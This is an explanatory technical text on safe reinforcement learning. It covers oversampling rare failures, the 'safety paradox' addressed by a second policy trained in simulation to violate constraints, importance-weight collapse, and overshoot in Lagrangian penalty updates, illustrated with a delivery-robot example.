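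A bad risk score can make the search worse than random. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) multiplies the probability of each scenario by $e^{\beta S}$, where $S$ is the scenario's risk score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. The paper proves that this makes failures more common only if they receive higher scores than non-failures. If overlooked failures have low scores, increasing $\beta$ makes them rarer in the test.

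### Reweighting events during an episode

Choosing the start state helps little if the danger arises later, such as when a pedestrian steps out at step 600. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead change the probabilities of random events at every step. Their method learns $v(s)$, the chance of eventual failure from state $s$. If an event leads from $s$ to $s'$ without ending the episode, the method multiplies its usual probability by $v(s')/v(s)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An event that triples the chance of failure therefore becomes about three times as likely in the test.

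Multiplying the weights for a whole episode would cause the problem described earlier, where small ratios compound over 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues avoid this by updating $v$ after each transition, using only that step's weight. They also set a minimum on the adjusted probabilities to keep the weights bounded.

In a test on a small grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving lava, the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. The method needed 552 episodes on average to estimate that rate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. That is 35 times fewer episodes but only about nine times fewer simulated steps, because the adjusted episodes were longer. The method requires a simulator that lets the trainer control its random events. Another option is to train a second policy to choose those events.

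### From a failed proof to new training episodes

With a simple enough policy and a known environment, a program can find failures without sampling. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, do this for decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests such as "is the pole leaning more than 3 degrees to the right?". One of their tasks is CartPole, where the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The constraint is that for 200 steps the pole must not lean too far and the cart must not leave its track. Their method repeats four steps:

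1. **Verify the policy.** The program starts with a box containing every possible start state. It cuts the box wherever the tree switches to a different action, works out where each piece can go in one step, and encloses each result in a new box. It repeats this until a box extends outside the safe region or 200 steps have passed.
2. **Trace violations back.** For each box that extends outside the safe region, the program reverses the recorded actions for 10 steps to find the states that led there. Starting from the violation itself would be useless, since it would be too late to recover.
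3. **Train from those states.** Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier states and half start in the usual ones, so that the policy keeps practising ordinary situations.
4. **Verify again.** The new policy replaces the old one only if the program can prove it safe for at least as many steps.

If no box extends outside the safe region within 200 steps, this proves that the enclosed states stay inside it for those steps. If a box does extend outside, the violation may not be real, because the boxes are slightly larger than the sets of states they enclose.

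Sampling alone can miss rare failures. In König and colleagues' experiments, one tree had an average score close to the maximum but violated the constraint from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start state.

In the second task, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A violation occurs when the policy doesn't reach the goal within 200 steps. Since any earlier action could be the cause, the program traces violations back to the start.

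König and colleagues compared VESPA with a procedure that differed only in starting every training episode from the usual start states. Both verified each new policy before accepting it. The CartPole step counts are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory.

| Measure | Initial policies | VESPA | Usual starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proved safe after two rounds | 63.8 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
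| CartPole: average steps proved safe at the end | 63.8 | 92.7 | 85.2 |
| CartPole: average reward at the end | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

On CartPole, the procedure with only the usual starts needed ten rounds to match what VESPA achieved in two. But no CartPole policy had a proof for the full 200 steps, and VESPA's policies lost about 15% of their reward. The researchers think the reward fell because the new training episodes stopped at step 200, while the reward covers 500 steps.

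The MountainCar result is weaker evidence that choosing start states helps, because the difference could be due to chance. Among runs paired by initial policy and random seed, only VESPA found a proof in 11 pairs, and only the comparison procedure did in 4 pairs.

VESPA also requires known dynamics and a policy small enough to verify. CartPole has only four state variables, but a delivery robot with cameras has thousands, and it shares the pavement with people whose behaviour nobody can model exactly. A trainer could still apply the idea without verification by starting new episodes a few seconds before a recorded violation, if the simulator can restore earlier states.

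### Oversampling difficult conditions

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* introduces CeSoR, which makes learning from the worst rollouts less wasteful by oversampling difficult conditions. It finds these conditions with the *cross-entropy method*, a general technique for moving a sampling distribution towards rare outcomes.

Suppose 20 of 100 deliveries are on busy streets and 80 are on quiet ones, and 12 of the worst 20 deliveries are on busy streets. Busy streets make up 60% of the bad deliveries, so the sampler sends 60 of the next 100 deliveries to busy streets. If the rate of bad deliveries on each type of street stays the same, the next batch contains 36 bad deliveries on busy streets and 4 on quiet ones. This doubles the number of bad deliveries to learn from, from 20 to 40.

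Now 90% of the sampled bad deliveries are on busy streets, so without correction the sampler would choose busy streets even more often. Importance weights of $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$ for busy streets and $0.8/0.4 = 2$ for quiet ones prevent this. The weighted counts are 12 and 8 again, and the sampler keeps choosing busy streets 60% of the time. The policy update uses the same weights.

CeSoR draws 20% of each batch from the usual conditions, because the difficult conditions may change as the policy improves. It also limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5 to keep training numerically stable, which adds some bias. In the station example, the correct weight of 0.02 would become 0.2, and the estimated violation rate would be ten times too high. An error of that size may be tolerable in a training update, but not in a final safety test.

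Oversampling doesn't help if the algorithm ignores good behaviour. In one test, the short route through a maze passes a guard who sometimes demands a large payment, while a longer route avoids the guard. The standard algorithm learned from only the worst 5% of rollouts. Most updates were zero because all of these rollouts wandered until time ran out and got the same score. Up to half of the rollouts in a batch took the long route, but the algorithm didn't learn from them because none was in the worst 5%.

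CeSoR therefore starts by learning from all rollouts and gradually narrows to the worst 5%. In the maze, oversampling alone left the policy stuck, and gradual narrowing alone led it to the short route. The policy learned the long route only when the two were combined. In a driving task where the car ahead occasionally braked hard, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28%.

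The trainer has to control the conditions and decide which ones to vary. For a real delivery robot, the trainer could vary the route and the time of day, but not whether a child runs across the pavement.

### Keeping old failures in a separate buffer

Off-policy methods can also train on failures more often by replaying old ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of steps. In the paper's tests, the best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. The method stores safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one.

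As the policy improves, falls become rare. With a single buffer, nearly all the training data would eventually be safe, and the critic could forget what a fall looks like. The fixed ratio prevents this, but it also distorts the predictions. Suppose 1% of the states that the robot visits lead to a fall within the horizon. Training on 80% unsafe examples multiplies the odds of a fall by

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.01/0.99} = 396.$$

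A state with a true risk of 1% then gets a prediction of about 80%. The unsafe buffer may prevent forgetting, but the critic's predictions won't match real fall rates unless the trainer divides the odds by this factor. A trainer who only needs to rank states by risk can skip the correction. Ju and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that the buffer helps keep the critic calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

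Unlike single transitions, these labels can become wrong when the policy changes, because whether the robot fell within 25 steps also depends on what it did during those steps. The robot may now recover easily from a stumble that made it fall under an earlier policy, so the critic could become too cautious.

In tests with random pushes and uneven ground, Ju and colleagues' full system kept the robot upright more often than a policy without a shield or one with a different learned shield. They didn't test the same system with a single buffer, so the results don't show how much the separate buffers helped.

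Replaying failures can be harmful when the policy itself learns from them. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes this problem for goal-reaching policies. Early in training, the buffer fills with short rollouts that reach a nearby goal and then fail. The algorithm counts these rollouts as successes and reinforces the behaviour that led to the failure, which can keep the policy in dangerous situations.

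### When the trainer needs to correct for oversampling

Suppose the delivery robot averages 20 close steps per delivery on quiet streets, which make up 90% of its work, and 60 on crowded ones. Its expected cost is 24, within the budget of 25. If half of the training deliveries are on crowded streets, the unweighted average is 40, and an adjustable multiplier would keep penalizing a policy that already meets its budget. Weighting quiet-street deliveries by 1.8 and crowded-street ones by 0.2 brings the estimate back to 24. A trainer needs this correction whenever the constraint is on an average, violation rate or CVaR in normal use.

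The correction affects both the reported cost and which policy is best. Without a constraint, a policy that makes the best choice in every state is best for any mix of start states. With a limit on average cost, the robot can offset a high-cost crowded delivery with low-cost quiet ones, so the best policy depends on how common each kind is.

A ban on violations applies to every start state that can occur, however rare. VESPA doesn't need weights because it tries to make the policy safe from every start state, and the extra episodes give the policy more practice where the proof failed. A designer who also wants the robot to stay within 25 close steps on crowded streets should set a separate budget for those streets. The policy in the example would exceed that budget.

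Trainers can also change the distribution to give a policy more practice with difficult cases. Uesato and colleagues trained their racing car on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains a safety filter on trajectories along the edge of the safe region. After 30,000 passes through the data, a two-layer network trained this way had a failure rate of 30%, compared with 66% for one trained on uniform samples. For a three-layer network the rates were 45% and 50%, and the gap narrowed with longer training, so the main benefit was faster learning.

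## Why a safer policy sees fewer violations, and the use of a second policy to find them

As a policy becomes safer, its rollouts contain fewer examples of unsafe behavior. Suppose the delivery robot is too close to somebody on 3% of steps early in training and on 0.1% later. Its cost critic learns from random batches of 256 recent steps. An early batch contains about eight of these unsafe steps on average, while 77% of later batches contain none.

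A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the critic's estimates of risk get worse. The policy relies on those estimates to avoid danger, so it can then become less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

A policy produces fewer violations to learn from as it becomes safer, but when rewards are sparse, it produces more rewarded examples as it improves. A robot that earns a reward only at the right door may wander for thousands of episodes before it earns anything. After its first success, it returns to the door more often, which gives it more examples to learn from.

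The cycle should also be self-limiting, because a policy that becomes less safe produces violations again, and the critic can learn from them. The policy will probably become less safe from time to time rather than get steadily worse.

### Earlier evidence of relapses

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already reported such relapses. Even in toy problems, programs kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they went on learning. A large penalty didn't solve this, because the program stopped avoiding those states once the catastrophes had left its replay buffer. Saunders and colleagues saw the same instability in *Pong*. After a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The catastrophe rate fell only when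 they stopped training the network.

To address this, Lipton and colleagues kept old failures and trained a "fear model" on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. They then penalized the program for entering states the model rated dangerous. This resembles the separate buffer for unsafe examples described earlier. But replaying failures doesn't always help. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) restarted some episodes from start states that had led to crashes. The policy became more cautious, but its average reward didn't improve.

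Yang and colleagues argue that reweighting old data has limited value when the data contains few violations, so they produce new violations.

### The constraint decay function

Their critic estimates the *constraint decay function*, which measures how soon a policy will violate the constraint. Let $N$ be the step of the first violation in a rollout that starts from state $s$, with $N = \infty$ if there is none. The function is

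$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\gamma^{N(\tau)} \mid s_0 = s\big].$$

Yang and colleagues use a discount $\gamma$ of 0.97 for safety. A state's value is 1 if the policy violates the constraint now, 0.74 if it is certain to do so in 10 steps, 0.05 if it is certain to do so in 100 steps, and 0 if it never does. A 20% chance of a violation in 10 steps gives 0.15. The function ignores everything after the first violation, so it suits a constraint that forbids all violations, not one that allows a budget of 25.

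The critic can learn it from single transitions, with the target

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,F^\pi(s'),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current step is a violation and 0 otherwise. In theory a state is *feasible*, meaning that the policy will never violate the constraint from there, only if the value is exactly 0. A neural network almost never outputs exactly 0, so the algorithm counts any value up to 0.1 as feasible. With a discount of 0.97, a certain violation 76 or more steps away falls below that threshold.

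### Two theorems about the error

The first theorem concerns a critic that estimates $F^\pi(s)$ by averaging $\gamma^N$ over $K$ independent rollouts from $s$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $N$. If both are finite, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F^\pi(s)-F^\pi(s)}{F^\pi(s)}\right| \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

The left side is the expected error as a fraction of the true value. The right side is an upper bound on that error, and it grows when violations take longer to occur or when their timing varies more.

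The second theorem connects this variance to safety. It uses a measure $D(s)$ of the distance from a violation, such as the distance to an obstacle. A policy $\pi'$ is safer than $\pi$ in a state if its next step is less likely to reduce that distance:

$$P\big(D(s'_{\pi'}) < D(s)\big) \le P\big(D(s'_{\pi}) < D(s)\big).$$

If this holds throughout a set of states, the theorem gives $\sigma^2_{\pi'}(s) \ge \sigma^2_{\pi}(s)$ for every state in the set, under these assumptions:

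- The distance can change only by a limited amount in one step.
- The states are far from a violation, and the time needed for the first stretch towards it is only weakly correlated with the time needed for the rest.
- A violation is possible from these states under both policies, and each policy has at least a 50% chance of moving closer to one on its next step.

Together, the theorems imply that the upper bound on the error is larger for the safer policy, but they don't prove that the error itself is larger.

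### Testing the theorems on a random walk

Yang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a walker on a line, who moves one place towards a violation with probability $p$ and otherwise moves one place away. This example is simple enough that the error can be calculated exactly. In the table, the walker starts 10 places from the violation, the discount is 0.97, and the critic averages 100 rollouts.

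| Chance of moving towards the violation | Average steps to the violation | True value of $F$ | Standard error, relative to $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 0.69 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 51% | 500 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 40% | No violation in 98% of rollouts | 0.005 | 88% |

The relative error does grow as the walker becomes safer, but the theorem's limit on it is very loose. At 60% the limit is 521%, compared with an actual standard error of 6%. Nearly all of the 521% comes from the second term, which doesn't contain $K$. A million rollouts would reduce the actual error to almost nothing but leave the limit above 500%. (The paper's formula for the walker also overstates the variance tenfold in this case. It squares the distance of 10, but the variances of 10 independent stages simply add. The variance still grows as the walker becomes safer.)

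Neither theorem covers the last row of the table. If a policy has any chance of never violating the constraint, its average time to the first violation is infinite. The theorems therefore cover only policies that are certain to violate the constraint eventually, and all $K$ rollouts in the first theorem end in a violation. The theorems don't cover the kind of policy that training aims for, one that usually avoids violations. Violating rollouts are scarcest for such a policy, which may have only one or two in a batch of 100.

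The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. It changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the variance in every other state stays the same. But a rollout that starts in a neighbouring state can pass through the changed one, so the rollout's timing can change too.

A large relative error can also be harmless. In the last row, the true value is 0.005, so an estimate of twice that would still be far below the threshold of 0.1. An error matters when it makes a dangerous state look feasible or a feasible one look dangerous. In the table, this is a real risk only at 51%, where the true value is almost exactly at the threshold.

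### How the second policy works

*Feasible dual policy iteration*, or FDPI, trains a second policy to violate the constraint. Yang and colleagues call it the dual policy and the main one the primal policy. (In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), "dual policy iteration" also trains two policies, but the second one seeks the greatest safety.) Each round of training has five steps:

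1. The main policy takes one action, and the trainer stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. The trainer checks the running average share of states that the critic rates as feasible. If it is above 0.95, the second policy takes the next action. Otherwise the main policy takes that one as well. The second policy therefore collects half of the new data when it is active, and the total amount of data stays the same.
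3. The trainer updates a reward critic and two safety critics, one for each policy. Data from the other policy gets an importance weight.
4. The main policy learns to increase reward where its safety critic predicts that the action is feasible, and to reduce the predicted risk elsewhere. This rule comes from *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).
5. The second policy learns to increase its own predicted risk, subject to a limit on how far the two policies may differ.

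The delivery robot's second policy would follow much the same route but squeeze past people where the main policy waits. Yang and colleagues show this pattern in two navigation tasks, where the main policy steers around hazards and the second goes through them.

The switch in step 2 depends on the critic's own estimates. If the critic wrongly rates dangerous states as feasible, the share rises and the second policy starts to collect the violations that could correct the mistake. But if the critic rates too many safe states as dangerous, the share may never reach 0.95, leaving the second policy inactive.

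### Why the weights can collapse

The main policy may rarely reach the states that the second policy visits. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies the probability ratios of all the actions that led to a state:

$$w_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{\pi_p(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_d(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi_p$ is the main policy and $\pi_d$ the second. The exact correction would average this product over every route to the state, which is impractical, so FDPI uses only the route in the recorded rollout. Later actions can't affect the chance of reaching the state, so the product leaves them out.

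Yang and colleagues leave them out to reduce the variance of the weights. That often works, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives small examples in which dropping factors from such a product increases the variance of the estimate.

Suppose the main policy squeezes past a slow walker 10% of the time and the second policy does so 50% of the time. As in the earlier slow-walker example, the weights are 0.2 for squeezing past and 1.8 for waiting. After 20 slow walkers, a typical rollout from the second policy has 10 of each, so its weight is

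$$0.2^{10} \times 1.8^{10} \approx 0.00004.$$

The average weight is still 1 because a few rollouts have very large weights. One rollout in a million waits all 20 times and has a weight of about 127,000. The rollouts with the most squeezes have the smallest weights, so the examples that the second policy was meant to supply have almost no influence on the critic.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a general problem with weighting whole trajectories, since the variance can grow exponentially with their length. In its example, one policy usually moves clockwise around a circle and the other anticlockwise. Both spend the same share of time in every state, so the correct long-run weight for each state is 1, but the products along the trajectories still vary greatly. The paper proposes learning the ratio of state frequencies directly, which avoids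 the product.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the growth. They assume that the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The average ratio has to be 1, which makes the average logarithm $-\sigma^2/2$. After $t$ steps the variance of the product is

$$e^{t\sigma^2} - 1,$$

while the median weight is only $e^{-t\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the variance is about 22,000 and the median weight is 0.007. Cai and colleagues train language models, where each step is one piece of text. They replace the product with its $t$-th root, which keeps the variance small but no longer corrects the average exactly.

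### What the limit on divergence buys

FDPI keeps the product and limits how far apart the policies can be, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For actions drawn from the second policy, this divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_d/\pi_p)$, which is about 0.51 in the slow-walker example. Keeping it small makes a typical weight shrink more slowly and keeps the second policy near the places that the main policy visits. FDPI limits the divergence in both directions and enforces the limits with adjustable multipliers.

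The main experiments use a high divergence limit of 5. A divergence of 5 at every step would shrink a typical weight by a factor of about 150 per step. In Cai and colleagues' example, the divergence is 0.005 per step, a thousandth of FDPI's limit, and the weights still collapse over 1,000 steps. FDPI's limit therefore can't prevent a collapse by itself. However, the divergence may have stayed far below 5 in practice, and weights restart at 1 in each episode, so states near the start of an episode keep more of their weight.

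The limit does seem to matter, however. Over eight tasks, FDPI incurred on average 0.2% of the cost of PPO, which ignores cost, when the limit was 2, 0.3% when it was 5 and 6% when it was 10. In one task, where a car-like robot pushes an object, FDPI with a limit of 10 incurred 39% of PPO's cost and earned almost no reward.

It is less clear that FDPI needs the weights. As with replayed transitions, the critic's targets remain valid whichever policy collected the data. The weights affect how much each state counts in training the critic, and a trainer might prefer dangerous states to count for more. The paper's ablation tests vary the feasibility threshold, the threshold for activating the second policy and the divergence limit, but none removes the weights.

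### Results on 14 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and about two million steps per run. Eight tasks involve driving a robot around hazards, and six limit the speed of a walking, running or swimming robot. The cost limit was 0. FDPI had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms across all 14 tasks, and nearly the highest average reward.

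The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the second policy. The table covers the six tasks for which the paper lists exact figures. Cost is the number of violating steps per episode, averaged over the last 10% of training, and is shown with its standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Cost without second policy | Cost with second policy | Reward without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
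| Simple robot driving to goals | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 / 25.8 |
| Simple robot pushing an object | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 / 22.7 |
| One-legged hopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 | 2,948 / 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 / 5,270 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,787 / 2,620 |
| Half-cheetah runner | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,809 / 2,832 |

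The second policy clearly reduced cost in the first task. With only five seeds, the differences for pushing and hopping could easily be due to chance, and the last two tasks had almost no violations left to remove. A simple penalty method had a slightly lower cost than FDPI for pushing, 0.38.

The training curves fit the paradox better than these averages do. Cost stayed close to zero with the second policy, but without it, cost was usually low and kept spiking, even at the end of training.

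Yang and colleagues also measured the share of violating steps in the replay buffer. This share was below 1% in nearly all tasks without the second policy, and about ten times higher in most of them with it. The buffer could hold two million steps, enough for the whole run, so old violations stayed in it but became a smaller share as safe steps accumulated.

In four driving tasks, the researchers compared the critics' predictions with values calculated from recorded trajectories, using 100,000 states collected after training. FDPI's errors clustered tightly around zero, but were much more spread out without the second policy.

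These results support the claim that a critic improves when it sees more violations, but they don't show that the violations have to be new. Yang and colleagues call additional violating samples "the only way" to break the paradox, yet their comparisons don't include an algorithm that replays old violations more often. Including one would show whether the second policy is worth the added complexity.

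How much the second policy is used also affects cost. In the eight-task comparison, activating it at a feasible share of 0.9 instead of 0.95 reduced cost from 0.3% of PPO's to 0.1%. Activating it at 0.5 raised cost to 2%, possibly because too much of the data then came from places that the main policy doesn't visit.

### Another reason for bad critics

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for violations during training. In two constrained algorithms, the critics consistently predicted lower costs than the average measured over 1,000 episodes.

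They attribute this to choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too low for the same reason as in the multiple comparisons problem. When a policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, the actual cost therefore tends to be higher than predicted.

This bias can occur even when violations are common, so the safety paradox can't be the whole explanation. The two effects could also reinforce each other, because fewer violations make the estimates noisier, and choosing the lowest of several noisier estimates leads to a larger underestimate.

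Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states in a memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, so they need no violating policy. They report far fewer violations with similar reward. This is evidence that a trainer can improve a critic by making better use of the violations the main policy has already committed.

### Violations on purpose

FDPI achieves its low costs by committing many more violations during training. In a run of two million steps, raising the share of violating steps from 0.5% to 5% would increase their number from 10,000 to 100,000. The second policy's violations would add far more than 0.09 per episode, so the costs in the results table can't include them.

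Yang and colleagues restrict the method to simulators for this reason. They aim for a safe policy at the end of training, not for safety during training. For a robot that learns in the real world, they suggest letting violations happen only inside a model of the environment and refining the model with data from safe behaviour.

sTRPO, introduced in *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses an unsafe policy for a different purpose. It trains the unsafe policy to find high-risk behaviour, then reduces the main policy's overlap with it at each update. FDPI needs the two policies to stay close so that the violations are relevant, whereas sTRPO pushes them apart. The unsafe policy can come from any reinforcement learning algorithm, trained in simulation. The paper reports significantly fewer violations than seven other methods on Safety-Gymnasium,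 with competitive reward.

However, overlap with an unsafe policy is an imperfect measure of danger. An unsafe delivery robot also drives normally along empty pavements, so avoiding everything it does would rule out harmless actions. It may also have learned only one way to endanger people, such as squeezing past slow walkers. A main policy that avoids doing this could still cut in front of them.

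## Updating the policy with a penalty that adapts to measured cost

The delivery robot's batch averaged 31 close steps per delivery, 6 over its budget of 25. The most common way to update the policy in response to this excess is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the size of the penalty after every batch.

### The Lagrangian

The method works with a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

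$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. Suppose we fix a policy and minimize $\mathcal{L}$ over $\lambda$. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without limit. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is $J_R(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the most reward among those within budget, which is the solution of the constrained problem.

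*Primal-dual* algorithms search for this solution by alternating between a small change to the policy that raises $\mathcal{L}$ and a small change to $\lambda$ that lowers it. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the right multiplier is at most the episode length divided by the Slater constant. The robot's safest possible cost is 5, which gives a Slater constant of 20, so its multiplier is at most 1,000/20 = 50.

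### One batch through PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the version of this method built on PPO. The trainer first averages the costs of the 20 deliveries, which gives $\hat J_C = 31$, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, the multiplier rises by $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$, say from 0.5 to 0.8.

Next the trainer computes reward and cost advantages for every recorded action. In the slow-walker example, squeezing past has a cost advantage of +8. Suppose its reward advantage is +5. The trainer combines the two:

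$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

At the old multiplier of 0.5, squeezing past would have scored $(5-4)/1.5 = 0.67$, so the update would have made it more common. At 0.8 it scores $(5-6.4)/1.8 = -0.78$, so the update makes it rarer. The division by $1+\lambda$ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), who found that a large multiplier could otherwise cause excessively large policy changes. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined score would become outdated whenever $\lambda$ changed.

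Finally, the trainer adjusts the network to raise the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The policy used to squeeze past half the time. Lowering that probability improves the objective until it reaches 40%, where $r = 0.8$, and lowering it further gains nothing. Clipping removes the incentive for a large step but doesn't forbid one, whereas trust-region methods limit the step explicitly.

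### Overshoot

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses. It keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget, so it is highest just as the cost gets back to 25, and it then pushes the cost further down. Suppose a multiplier of 1 would hold the robot's cost steady, and every 0.1 above or below 1 lowers or raises the next batch's cost by 0.5. Even with no sampling noise, the first 12 batches would look like this:

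| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 31.0 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 27.1 |
| Multiplier after update | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The cost falls to 18.1, well below the budget, and the robot gives up reward to reach that level. By batch 12 it is over budget again, and in this simple model the cycle continues indefinitely.

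Real training runs are less regular, but Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the table. They also note that convergence proofs for these methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Many over-budget policies may therefore collect rollouts before the penalty takes full effect.

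The oscillation also affects which rollouts enter the training data. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that unstable multipliers lead off-policy algorithms to repeatedly sample high-reward, high-risk policies.

### What sampling noise does to the multiplier

Suppose the policy's true cost is 22 and the standard error of a batch average is 4.5. The policy is within the budget of 25, so the correct multiplier is 0. About a quarter of batches will still average more than 25 and raise the multiplier. The other batches should lower it, but it can't go below 0. Starting from 0, the multiplier therefore rises by 0.034 on average. If the policy stayed the same, the multiplier would average about 0.07 in the long run. This small penalty reduces reward somewhat, and it grows with the noise.

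Rare disasters cause a more dangerous error. Suppose 3% of deliveries have the maximum cost of 1,000 and the rest have none. The true average is 30, which is 5 over budget, but 54% of batches contain no disaster. Each of these clean batches lowers the multiplier by

$$0.05 \times 25 = 1.25,$$

exactly as it would for a policy that was perfectly safe. A batch with one disaster averages 50 and raises the multiplier by 1.25 again. The changes are right on average as long as the multiplier stays above zero, but the penalty can shrink for several rounds while the policy remains over budget. Larger batches would help, though each update would then take longer to arrive.

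When the budget is zero, the multiplier can't fall, because no batch has a negative cost. This doesn't guarantee safety, since PPO-Lagrangian still violated the constraint in tests that He and colleagues ran with a limit of zero.

### Good averages, bad policies

The average cost in the table is 24.8, which is within budget, yet six of the 12 batches are over it. This follows from the update rule. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the measured excess, so adding up $K$ updates gives

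$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat J_k - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero as training continues. The average cost over all batches therefore ends up at or below the budget, but individual batches can still exceed it.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this *error cancellation*. In their extreme case, an algorithm alternates between an unsafe policy and an overly cautious one. Its total error can be zero even though it is unsafe in every other episode.

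There are two ways to add up errors over training. *Weak regret* adds all differences from the target, positive and negative, while *strong regret* adds only the positive ones. For the costs in the table, the weak total is −1.9 and the strong total is 25.9. Earlier guarantees for primal-dual algorithms covered only the weak total. They apply to a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random for each episode, but a trainer normally deploys the last policy. If training stopped after batch 2, that policy might have a cost of 31.

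Müller and colleagues make the last policy converge by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a small leak in the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The leak damps the oscillation, but it also shifts the point where the multiplier settles to $J_C - d = \tau\lambda$, which is slightly over budget, so $\tau$ has to be small. If $\tau$ is chosen according to the number of training episodes, strong regret per episode provably shrinks towards zero. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already achieved this with a less efficient algorithm, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the rate.

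Müller and colleagues' proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. In their small simulated examples, the standard algorithm kept accumulating strong regret, so error cancellation also happens in practice. For neural networks, the evidence for the available fixes is experimental.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that has to hold a room at a set temperature. The standard update is *integral* control, which responds only to accumulated error. Their PID method adds a *proportional* term for the current error and a *derivative* term for its recent rise:

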